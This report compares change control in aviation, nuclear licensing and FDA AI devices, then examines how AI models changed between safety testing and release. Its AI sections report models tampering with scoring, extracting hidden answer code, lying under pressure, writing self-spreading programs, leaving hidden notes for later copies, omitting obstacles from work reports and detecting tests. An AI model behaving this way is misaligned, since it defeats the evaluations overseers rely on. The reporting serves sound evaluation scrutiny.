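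Part 52 adds rules for plants that use a certified design. The certification divides the design description into tiers, with the most important features and the checks that the finished plant must pass in Tier 1, and most of the detail in Tier 2. An owner can depart from Tier 2 without the NRC's prior approval if the change doesn't affect Tier 1 or the technical specifications and passes tests much like those in section 50.59, plus further tests for severe accidents. A departure from Tier 1 needs both an exemption and a licence amendment, and the NRC considers whether it would make supposedly identical plants less alike. A change with little effect on safety can therefore still need approval because the feature is described in Tier 1.

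These tiers would apply to a buyer of NuScale's certified 50-megawatt design. The 77-megawatt version has a standard design approval but no certification, so a company with a combined licence based on that version would use the ordinary tests in section 50.59.

The owner carries out the evaluation, just as an aircraft manufacturer classifies its own changes. At the San Onofre plant in California, for example, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in both reactors between 2009 and 2011 with units that had more tubes and different supports. It concluded under section 50.59 that the new design itself did not need the NRC's prior approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked after less than a year of use, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that agency inspectors had missed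 weaknesses in the company's evaluation. A full review might also have missed the vibration that wore out the tubes, since the designers' calculations had not predicted it.

### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to set strict thresholds for demanding changes to a reactor once construction has started. The thresholds would apply to changes the NRC imposes, while section 50.59 would still govern changes the owner makes. These limits on the NRC would make the early review more important, because it would have less freedom to act on a problem it noticed later.

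The tests described above predate the NRC's 2026 proposal to rewrite its licensing rules. The NRC drafted Part 53, its newer licensing route, with a separate procedure for evaluating changes. The October 2026 rule on test data from government demonstration reactors requires a disclosure much like section 105's, except that the company compares two reactors instead of two versions of a document.

In June 2026, the FAA proposed updating its standards for large aircraft and engines. The U.S. Department of Transportation says the aim is to reduce the need for exemptions and special conditions during certification. If the ordinary standards cover more of the technology in common use, fewer features will count as novel. That is reasonable for features the new standards cover well, but section 105's novelty checks would catch fewer changes. The FAA would then depend more on manufacturers to report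 changes on the grounds that they affect safety.

### What triggers a report, and how small changes add up

Both systems combine several triggers, and each trigger has a different weakness.

| Trigger | In aviation | In nuclear power | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on safety | Major changes; changes that materially alter safety information | More than a minimal increase in accidents or their consequences | A danger that the company has underestimated |
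| Novelty | Milestone checks for novel or unusual systems | New types of accident or malfunction | A familiar feature that becomes more powerful |
| Departure from a written baseline | Comparison with the manufacturer's earlier submission | Comparison with the safety report, operating limits and design tiers | Anything the baseline leaves out |

A reporting rule is easiest to apply when it is triggered by any departure from a written baseline, because an engineer can compare two numbers without first deciding whether the difference is dangerous. If the FAA's engineers had held a document that gave the MCAS limit as 0.6 degrees, and Boeing had been obliged to report any departure from it, Boeing would have had to report the change even if nobody had judged the hazard correctly. But an aircraft programme makes thousands of changes, and a regulator that received reports of all of them could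 overlook the one that mattered. Both agencies therefore add a threshold, such as "materially" or "more than minimal", but a manufacturer could then make many changes in a row that each stay below it.

If Boeing had raised the MCAS limit by 20% at a time, eight increases would have taken it from 0.6 to about 2.6 degrees. An engineer might reasonably have judged each step too small to matter. Under section 105, much would depend on which submission the engineer used for comparison. The total change would soon be obvious against the original figure, but if the company updated that figure after every increase, the engineer would never see a change of more than 20%.

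The nuclear rule has this problem in its text. When an owner evaluates a change, the baseline includes the changes it has already made under section 50.59, even those it has not yet sent to the NRC. Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed treats an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the remaining margin. Suppose the limit is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the plant's calculated dose is 5, which leaves a margin of 20. The first change can add 2 rem, the second 1.8 and so on, so that after *n* changes the margin is:

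20 × 0.9ⁿ

After ten changes the margin would be about 7 rem and the dose about 18 rem. An owner who proposed that 13 rem increase in one step would need the NRC's approval, because it uses 65% of the original margin, but ten separate changes could each go ahead without approval. The dose would still never exceed the limit, and the guidance sets lower ceilings for some accidents. The NRC receives the periodic summaries and an updated safety report, so its staff can see the trend, but only after the owner has made the changes.

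Aviation has a partial remedy. When the FAA decides whether a change to a certified aircraft is "significant", it must consider the change together with all relevant earlier ones, according to the eCFR. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. This decision mainly determines whether the manufacturer must meet the latest safety standards or can use older ones. The rule does not require anyone to add up the small changes a company makes between submissions.

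Adding up the changes would not always be enough, because they can also interact. Boeing removed the g-force condition from MCAS and raised its limit on stabilizer movement in the same redesign. Suppose it had made these changes a year apart. Removing the g-force condition alone would have let a false sensor reading trigger MCAS in ordinary flight, but each activation would have moved the stabilizer only 0.6 degrees, which a pilot could reverse with three seconds on the trim switch. Raising the limit alone would have let MCAS move the stabilizer much further, but only during an unusually tight manoeuvre. An engineer who assessed either change against the original design would have found some protection still in place. To see the danger, the engineer assessing the second change would have had to know about the first and repeat the analysis of a false sensor reading with both changes included.

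## Should a design be frozen before the review begins?

A complete freeze is rarely sensible, because tests expose faults that the manufacturer must fix. Regulators can still control when and how a design changes. The FAA would not take part in test flights of Boeing's 777X until the aircraft was more mature. The NRC licensed two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, then amended each licence more than 180 times. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medical device that uses AI, it can also approve a set of future changes.

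### The case for a freeze

A test result belongs to the version that someone tested. If the design changes afterwards, engineers have to work out which results still hold and repeat the others. Suppose a manufacturer completes 200 flight tests and then makes ten changes, each of which invalidates 5% of the results that were still good. The share that survives is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The manufacturer would have to repeat about 80 tests, but none if it had made the same ten changes before testing.

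This assumes that engineers know which results a change has invalidated, and they may not. Boeing decided that extending MCAS to low speeds did not require a new safety assessment. If Boeing had finalized the design before the FAA's engineers read about it, their documents could not have gone out of date through such a change.

In engineering, a frozen design can usually be changed only through a formal decision. If Boeing had frozen MCAS before March 2016, and the FAA's safety engineers had been among those who had to agree to reopen it, Boeing's managers could not have approved the change alone. The engineers would also have learned the new limit before anyone flew it.

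### The case against

MCAS is equally good evidence against a freeze. Boeing redesigned it to fix a handling problem found in test flights. If the rules had forbidden any change after the first flight, the FAA would have had to reject the aircraft or certify it with that problem. Boeing was right to look for a remedy, even though it chose a dangerous one and did not analyse it properly.

A freeze can also discourage people from looking for faults. If reopening a design means months of delay, an engineer who finds a problem late has a reason to call it minor. If only part of the design is frozen, engineers make their changes in whatever is still easy to alter. By March 2016 the MAX was already flying, so new software was far cheaper than a new wing or tail.

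A company may also freeze the version under review while it develops another, as NuScale did when it left its first application at 50 megawatts. The review then stays consistent, but it covers a product the company may never build.

The strength of these arguments depends on how far along the project is. While a design is mostly drawings, changing it costs little and a freeze would lock in guesses. Once most of the tests have been run, each change puts much more evidence in doubt.

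### Waiting for a mature design: the Boeing 777X

The 777X is a family of large twin-engine airliners based on Boeing's older 777, and the 777-9 is the first model due to enter service. Boeing needed a Type Inspection Authorization from the FAA to begin certification flight tests. AviationPros' *Citing a Serious Flight Test Incident and Lack of Design Maturity* explained that without it, Boeing could not take FAA staff on test flights or start collecting certification data. Boeing proposed starting with a small number of test plans, and its authorised organisation thought the FAA should consider the idea.

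The FAA refused on 13 May 2021. Ian Won, the acting manager of the FAA office overseeing Boeing, gave eleven reasons, including these:

- Boeing had not finished the second and third reviews of how it had developed the common core system, a set of shared computing resources used by about 56 aircraft functions.
- The FAA had no preliminary safety assessment to review, so Boeing had not met its own requirements for this stage.
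- The safety analysis for the common core system wrongly reused data from another aircraft, the 787.
- Boeing was about to release a major update to the flight-control software. It included a fix for an incident in December 2020, when the aircraft had pitched without a command.
- Boeing planned late changes to the electronics that control the flight-control actuators, and had to make sure that these did not introduce new kinds of failure.

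Won expected certification in mid to late 2023 at the earliest. If the FAA authorised the flights in 2021, Boeing would keep changing the aircraft for two more years, and both sides would have to analyse the changes and repeat tests. That could also take FAA staff away from other projects.

The FAA had handed approval of the main safety assessments for MCAS back to Boeing, but on the 777-9 it kept the decision on the common core system's development and would not start the flights without the evidence.

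Boeing made the first certification flight of the 777-9 on 12 July 2024, after the FAA granted authorisation, according to Reuters' *Boeing begins 777-9 certification flight trials with US FAA* (2024). That was 38 months after the refusal, but the refusal did not cause all of the delay. Boeing had to finish the missing work in any case, and it would probably have had to repeat many tests flown with the 2021 software. It did lose the chance to learn from early certification flights, which is hard to quantify, and it had to park the aircraft it had already built for customers.

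Waiting did not produce a finished design either. In August 2024, a month after the first certification flight, Boeing grounded the test aircraft because a part that carries the engine's thrust to the airframe had failed. Test flights resumed in January 2025.

Testing also showed that a seal in the GE9X engine was less durable than its maker, GE Aerospace, had expected. GE redesigned the seal and began shipping engines with the new version in the third quarter of 2026. The aircraft's certification work can continue with the old seal while the FAA certifies the new one separately, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* (2026). Airlines will therefore receive engines that differ from some of those in the certification tests. Test results from engines with the old seal should still hold if the new seal only lasts longer, but not if it also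 changes how the engine performs.

By July 2026 Boeing had completed half of the planned certification testing, according to its *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026). The FAA had granted most of the authorisations in phases, much as Boeing had suggested in 2021. Boeing was still waiting for the fifth phase and for permission to test the aircraft for long routes far from an airport.

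The first half of the testing took two years, including the five-month grounding. At that pace, the second half would last until mid-2028. In September, Boeing was preparing for further delays, according to dpa-AFX's *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026). In late October, it still expected to deliver the first 777-9 in 2027, according to Airways' *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash* (2026). Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* (2026), however, predicted another delay to certification.

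### Approving first and amending later: the AP1000 at Vogtle

Southern Nuclear built Vogtle Units 3 and 4, two 1,100-megawatt reactors of Westinghouse's AP1000 design, under combined licences. The NRC had first certified the AP1000 in 2006. According to Power Magazine's *Vogtle Gets Green Light*, the NRC approved the Vogtle licences in February 2012 after almost four years of review, and Southern at that time expected Unit 3 to start operating in 2016.

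The design kept changing during construction. Roberts, in *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, counted 215 licensing actions that the NRC approved for the two units between 2012 and 2022. These were licence amendments, exemptions and requests to use alternatives to the normal requirements. Unit 3's licence had reached amendment 125 by August 2018 and amendment 188 by November 2021, an average of about 19 a year.

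The amendments varied widely in importance:

- Amendments 125 and 124, one for each unit, dealt with wording and consistency. The NRC announced them in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tier 1 and Tier 2\* Editorial and Consistency Changes* (2018).
- Another pair concerned compliance with an engineering code and alternative rules for pressure tests after construction, the subject of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarification of ASME Code Section III Compliance and Alternative Requirements* (2019).
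- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2020) allowed changes to the design figures for two safety systems, one that lowers the reactor's pressure in an accident and one that supplies it with water.
- Amendments 188 and 186 changed the description of components inside the reactor vessel, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes to Tier 1 Information Regarding Invessel Components* (2021).

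The number of amendments is a poor measure of how much the reactor's design changed, because two hundred corrections to the wording could matter less than one change to an emergency valve.

To keep construction moving, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let Southern file a preliminary amendment request to go ahead with a change at the company's own risk while staff reviewed the full application. The plant could then differ from its licence for a time, with the NRC's knowledge. In a self-assessment, the NRC praised its staff for handling both preliminary and full requests promptly, but its reviewers looked only at the staff's work and had no formal assessments from the companies involved.

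Southern also tried to reduce the number of changes that needed approval. In December 2017 it asked to use the lighter Tier 2 procedure for some details classed as Tier 2*, which owners normally cannot change without the NRC's approval. It sent six supplements to this request over the next nine months, according to the NRC's evaluation.

Unit 3 entered commercial operation in July 2023, about seven years late. Construction problems and Westinghouse's 2017 bankruptcy probably explain far more of the delay than the amendments do, but a change near the end could still be expensive. A problem with a pipe brace during Unit 3's startup led to amendment 189. The main cost was interest on billions of dollars invested in a plant that was not yet earning money, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Got Right at Vogtle 3*. The institute, a research group that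 supports nuclear power, thought the same repair might not delay Unit 4 at all, because that reactor still had other work left.

This arrangement stops a company from changing the most important parts of the approved design without the regulator's knowledge. The company can still make smaller changes on its own judgment, and staff might not review amendments in combination.

The checks on the finished plant also changed. The NRC's original licence required Unit 3 to pass 875 checks, but later licensing actions reduced this to 398. The reduction does not prove that the requirements were relaxed, because merging overlapping checks can shorten the list without weakening it. However, anyone comparing the plant with its original licence would also have to compare two sets of acceptance criteria.

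Nuclear Engineering International reported that Westinghouse has since applied to renew the AP1000's certification for 40 years and to include changes approved at Vogtle. If the NRC approves, later buyers could start from the corrected design. If the NRC had refused all changes after 2012, Vogtle's owners would have had to build the faults into both units or abandon the project.

### Agreeing the changes in advance: medical devices that use AI

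A company that makes AI software for hospitals may want to retrain it on new patient data several times a year. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of device application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to respond. If the company updated its software every quarter and needed a new decision each time, it would have an application under review almost all the time.

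A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid this. The company describes the changes it expects to make when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes later without another application. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI software two years later. The guidance asks for three things:

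1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

The FDA illustrates the boundary with the example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Under its plan, the company can retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects as many real emergencies. The company can release a retrained version if it passes the agreed tests.

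Suppose the company then finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. Even if the prediction is accurate, the company cannot add this claim under the plan and has to apply again. Staff may respond differently to a forecast than to an alarm about something already happening, and the agreed tests did not measure how well the software forecasts.

The plan takes extra work at the start, for both the company and the FDA, and saves time only if the company later makes the changes it predicted. It prevents the device from acquiring a new purpose through a series of updates. The law also limits gradual change from one product to the next. Companies often bring a new device to market by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA originally authorised, not a later update.

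Bad updates can still pass the agreed tests by luck. Suppose a retrained version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tries 20 such versions and the test results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The company could follow the plan each time and still have a 64% chance of ending up with an update that is not an improvement. Fresh test data for each attempt would not fix this, because every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The protocol would have to limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence as attempts accumulate.

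A plan also cannot anticipate everything. For example, if a hospital starts using the alarm on a ward with fewer nurses, people may take longer to respond even though the software is the same.

### Which early findings survive a change

Suppose a regulator examines the battery pack of an electric wheelchair during development. At a current of 40 amps in a room at 20 °C, the case reaches 58 °C. The regulator requires it to stay below 70 °C. The battery's heat output grows with the square of the current, and the rise in temperature is proportional to the heat. The regulator therefore calculates the temperature at higher currents as:

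temperature = 20 + 38 × (current / 40)²

At 45 amps this gives about 68 °C, so the regulator approves any current up to 45 amps. If the manufacturer then raises the current to 44 amps, the product will run hotter than the measured 58 °C but stay within the approved limit. At 50 amps the case would reach about 79 °C, so the manufacturer would have to improve the cooling or give up the change.

If the manufacturer instead fits a slimmer case that traps more heat, the 45-amp limit is no longer reliable and the regulator needs a new measurement. The requirement to stay below 70 °C still applies, and so does the method of running the battery at a known current and measuring the case's temperature.

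After NuScale raised its reactor's power, it could reuse an approved method for planning emergency zones but had to redo much of its accident analysis. The FDA can set the test for a retrained alarm before the new version exists, but it cannot use the old version's score as evidence that the new one will pass.

Test results can also sometimes remain valid after a design change. A strength test on a type of steel may still apply to a redesigned vessel if the steel, temperature and manufacturing method are the same. A test of how a whole aircraft responds to a fault depends on its software, sensors, speed and crew, so more kinds of changes can invalidate it.

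Methods and limits also hold only under certain conditions, which people can forget. Boeing kept its assumption that pilots would react within four seconds when it redesigned MCAS, though a slower response could do much more harm under the second design than under the first.

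## How far have AI models differed between safety testing and release?

The difference has ranged from a noticeable gain in capability to no further training after testing. In 2023, outside evaluators tested early versions of GPT-4 but never had the version OpenAI released. In 2026, evaluators received the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Developers usually describe the difference in a sentence or two and seldom publish scores for both versions, so outsiders can often tell that a model changed but not by how much.

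| Model | Version tested | What changed before release | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Early versions, by outside evaluators | It handled longer texts and solved some problems better | The final version still needed testing |
| o1, December 2024 | Near-final checkpoint, for the most dangerous abilities | It followed instructions and formats better | Earlier results still applied |
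| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Not described | Automated tests covered the launch candidates |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Early checkpoint, by Apollo Research | More training, including data left out by mistake | Later training largely fixed the problem |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Released version, in the final round | Nothing after the final round | The final round matched the release |
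| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | Near-final checkpoint | Not described | No explanation |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Several checkpoints and the release candidate | Not described | Testing ran throughout training |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Final checkpoint, and a version without safeguards | Not described | Outside evaluators had the final checkpoint |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved September 2026 | Pre-release version | OpenAI never released it | It fell short of company standards |
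| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | One checkpoint with several sets of safeguards | Stronger refusals | It adjusted refusals after finding weaknesses |

### GPT-4: the evaluators lacked the final model

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later split off as METR. The team tested whether the model could escape human control, for example by acquiring money, copying itself to other computers and avoiding shutdown. It found that the versions it tested were not effective at this.

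In the GPT-4 system card, published alongside the model, OpenAI disclosed that the evaluators had not had access to the final version and could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for a particular task. The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions, and wrote that the evaluators would need to test the final version and do their own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the risks reliably.

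The disclosure was frank but left the main question open. OpenAI knew its changes were relevant to the danger under test, unlike Boeing with MCAS, but it released the model without repeating the outside test.

GPT-4 had also become safer by launch. OpenAI published answers from an early version beside answers from the launch version, which refused harmful requests that the early one had fulfilled. The same months of work had made the model more capable of helping with something dangerous but more likely to refuse.

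### o1: did better instruction-following matter?

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. The analyst Dylan Patel soon noticed that, by OpenAI's own figures, it did worse in many ways than o1-preview, the trial version released in September. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the figures did not come from the release version. The company had run its tests for dangerous abilities on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions.

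The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported this exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and objected to nearly every part of it. He argued that OpenAI had published a document about o1 to support its release, but much of the data described a weaker model. He asked the company on 11 December which results applied to the released version, and had no substantive answer two days later.

A copy of the system card that has circulated since contains part of the answer to his question. In it, OpenAI lists two versions of the model, a near-final checkpoint and the one released on 5 December. OpenAI ran its tests for disallowed content on the released version, but the outside testing and its own tests for dangerous abilities used the near-final checkpoint. It said that the later improvements were in following formats and instructions, and that they came from incremental post-training on the same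 base model. It also said it had determined that the earlier results still applied.

OpenAI's reasoning is plausible for tests of knowledge, because learning to format answers properly does not teach a model any virology. The reasoning is weaker for tests that require the model to use tools, because a model can fail those by entering a command in the wrong format. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious, including some caused by the model misusing the tools provided.

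Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and fails 60, and 42 of those failures (70%) are spurious. If better instruction-following let the model complete half of those 42 tasks, its successes would rise from 40 to 61. The effect on o1 may have been much smaller, but OpenAI's explanation did not include a score that would show its size.

Roon also argued that these tests were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off what it can do. This makes the choice of version more important, because ruling out danger requires an upper limit on what the final model can do, and a weaker checkpoint's score shows only what the final model can do at least. Mowshowitz thought o1 was probably not dangerous in this way, but he worried that the same mistakes could later lead a company to classify a high-risk model as lower risk.

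### The 2025 dispute over checkpoints

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that it was "bad practice" to evaluate one model and release another, according to Outsource Accelerator. The newspaper's article, published on 11 April 2025, mainly reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to run their evaluations. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

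According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Even if a checkpoint and the final model had nearly identical training, they might behave differently. OpenAI would have had to run the same tests on both to show that they behaved the same way.

The newspaper found a larger gap in another kind of test. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning versions of its models to test how much they could help someone with, for example, a biological weapon, but it had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, a newer reasoning model, gave a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o and none for the newer models. The "nearly identical" defence does not apply here, because the tested model was a full generation older.

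Five days after the article, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. According to the models' system card, OpenAI had given outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR, which measures how well AI models work on their own, evaluated earlier checkpoints over 15 days. OpenAI ran its own tests throughout training and finished with an automated round on the launch candidates.

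That last round is a reasonable answer to the complaint about o1, at least for tests that a computer can run and mark, but it would not repeat what METR did. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts. On one task, which asked it to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, and someone had to notice that the impossibly good times were fake. An automated round built to measure ability might count such cheating as success, so it could miss a change in how often the model cheats after further training.

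OpenAI also asked outside testers to compare the models' answers to requests that included images. The testers used several near-final checkpoints of each model, and OpenAI combined the results. The released model could be better or worse than the average of those checkpoints.

### Claude Opus 4: a warning about an early version

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, had examined an early version and advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. In Apollo's test scenarios, this version had tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

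Anthropic published the warning in its system card and explained that early checkpoints had been too ready to obey harmful instructions from whoever set up the model, partly because it had mistakenly left out training data prepared to prevent this. It added the data, trained the model further and ran its own tests on later versions. It concluded that the released model was not dramatically more inclined to sabotage or deception than models already on the market, but remained concerned that such behaviour might occur at low rates.

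The card contained no second assessment from Apollo on the released model, so the published evidence that the problem was gone came from Anthropic. The FAA had likewise left Boeing's own staff to approve the corrected autoflight assessment. Anthropic did better in one respect, by telling the public what the outside evaluator had found and which version the finding concerned.

### GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6

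By late 2025, some developers were stating which version they had tested. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared the safety testing of eight companies' models. It found that the final round of tests used the released versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

This is good evidence about the final round of testing and weaker evidence about earlier rounds. The institute recorded the finding under biological and chemical risks and also listed tests of GPT-5 by outside groups such as SecureBio. A developer could run its last tests on the released model even if its outside evaluators had tested an earlier version.

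xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, was less exact about Grok 4 Fast, a quicker and cheaper relative of Grok 4. On this point, the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says only that xAI ran all its evaluations on a near-final release checkpoint. It does not describe what xAI changed afterwards or why the results would still hold.

A released model can differ from the tested one in its instructions as well as its training. xAI tested honesty with 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie, and Grok 4 Fast lied in 47% of cases with its reasoning switched on. The rate fell to 21% when xAI added a few lines telling the model to answer truthfully. In one passage of the model card, xAI wrote that it had built this kind of instruction into Grok 4 Fast, but in another it wrote that the public product's instructions contained nothing explicit about deception. The second passage is more specific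 and appears next to the results, so users probably got the version that lied more often.

Anthropic tested a broader range of versions of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026: several checkpoints with safety training, several "helpful-only" checkpoints without it, and the final release candidate. Testing the helpful-only versions shows what the model can do when it does not refuse, while testing the release candidate makes the results more relevant to the released product. Testing during development also gives the company a chance to notice a dangerous ability before the model is finished.

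### The newest reports

METR evaluated the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. It also had access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a "railfree" version with safeguards removed (METR, 2026). This was much better access than METR's predecessor had for GPT-4.

METR had the right version of GPT-5.6 Sol but still did not get a clear result. METR tries to estimate the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time the task would take a person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts to cheat.

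OpenAI also changed GPT-5.6 after release, and in August 2026 it published new safety tests for the updated model. It tested for problems such as disallowed content at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most use, and tested the model's abilities at the highest setting to find their upper limit. Each choice is reasonable, but the safety tests did not measure how often the model refuses harmful requests at the highest setting. The reasoning setting can affect a model's behavior, as it did with Grok 4 Fast, which was more dishonest with reasoning off than on.

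OpenAI's model updates also make its system cards harder to compare. OpenAI warned in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that scores for older models might come from later versions of those models, and so might not match the scores published at launch. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score changes between two cards, the cause may be an update to the model rather than a mistake in either card.

OpenAI added six dated entries to the Astra card's change log within four weeks. Some added other products or clarified the wording. One corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on a set of health questions, because OpenAI had set up the original test wrongly.

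#### Testing the model without its usual safeguards

A company can release the same checkpoint that evaluators tested and still give the public a different product, because it may add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Evaluators often ask the company to turn these off during testing so they can see what the model would do if someone bypassed them.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks when it tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra could break into a simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public use. OpenAI attached a similar note to its own results for Astra, which got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those results came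 from a special access arrangement called Daybreak Blue, not the default product.

This kind of difference is deliberate, and the evaluators disclosed it. It would mislead only readers who thought the scores measured what any member of the public could do with the model. The version without safeguards is the right one to test if the worry is that thieves might steal the model or users might defeat its safeguards.

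### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's safety test results. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reported that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what the user had authorised and the other on reporting what it had done.

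OpenAI shelved one GPT-6.1 model but used the same version number for a separate model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in late October, covers Terra and gives its results on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), health and alignment. The name "GPT-6.1" alone therefore doesn't identify which model OpenAI shelved.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news of the cancellation. It is not clear from the numbers whether it is GPT-6.1 Astra with more training or a model developed along a different path from GPT-6 Astra. The difference matters because it bears on whether OpenAI corrected the fault or avoided it.

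OpenAI's published results suggest that one of the shelved model's problems, poor reporting, had not entirely gone. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that instructions it had added in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. A customer who uses the model through another product may not have those instructions.

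Mowshowitz was not reassured by the similar alignment scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and he expects tests to become more misleading as models detect them more often. If he is right, a model can behave differently after release than it did in testing, even if the company has not changed it.

#### What the biology testers saw

The most detailed public account of a model changing during outside testing is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, gives the dates:

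- 26 October: it received access to the model.
- 30 October: it sent OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- 6 November: it received updated configurations intended for launch.
- 13 November: it delivered its final report.
- 17 November: OpenAI released the model.

One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help evade the checks that companies run before making DNA to order. With the biological classifiers switched off, earlier OpenAI models refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them. It sometimes replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio considered this less risky but still a problem, because the user could apply the method to the original sequence.

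After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100% of the requests with the classifiers still off. The versions with full production safeguards had blocked every request from the start, so ordinary users probably would not have noticed the weakness. It would have mattered to someone who could get past the classifiers, or to a customer for whom OpenAI had switched them off.

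SecureBio described all the versions it tested as having the same underlying checkpoint, even though refusals by the model itself went from almost none to all. OpenAI may have made the change through instructions rather than further training. It had trained GPT-6 Astra so that it could tighten the model's refusals for users it considered high-risk, and it reported adjusting GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals after finding that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. Whatever the method, a statement that the tested and released models share a checkpoint would not have disclosed the most important change in this review.

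SecureBio had a week with the updated configurations before its final report was due. If it had received only the October version, its report would have described a weakness that OpenAI had already fixed. It could not have found that weakness if it had received only the November version.

### Drift in both directions

A model can become more capable between testing and release, as GPT-4 did, or safer, as Anthropic concluded about Claude Opus 4. Later gains in ability weaken a finding that an early version cannot do something dangerous, while later safety training may make a finding that it behaves badly too harsh for the released model.

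A released model can also be less capable than the one a company first showed. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated an early o3 that scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, at the lower of two computing budgets. The o3 it released four months later scored 53% at its medium setting. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released model was different, tuned for use in products and run with less computing. A safety evaluator who tested the December version could have overestimated the product's abilities, although ARC-AGI-1 is not itself a safety test.

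A final model can be safer than its checkpoint in some ways and more dangerous in others, so calling it simply safer or more dangerous makes little sense. An evaluator might find that the model has become better at computer intrusion but also refuses more requests for help with it. The added refusals could matter more for an ordinary user, but the added skill could matter more for someone with a jailbreak that gets past them.

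Developers have an incentive to describe changes selectively, because they have more to gain from saying that a model has become safer since an embarrassing test than from saying that it has become better at something dangerous. OpenAI did disclose a change of the second kind for GPT-4. xAI described no change in either direction for Grok 4 Fast, which doesn't rule out either one.

### Where disclosure is too thin to tell

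The Future of Life Institute recorded no statement about which version was tested for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. This does not show that the companies tested a different version from the one they released. Google DeepMind described its biological and chemical tests in some detail, including the question sets and comparisons with human experts, and may well have run them on the final model. For R1 and Qwen3-Max, the institute found no mention of biological or chemical tests on any version.

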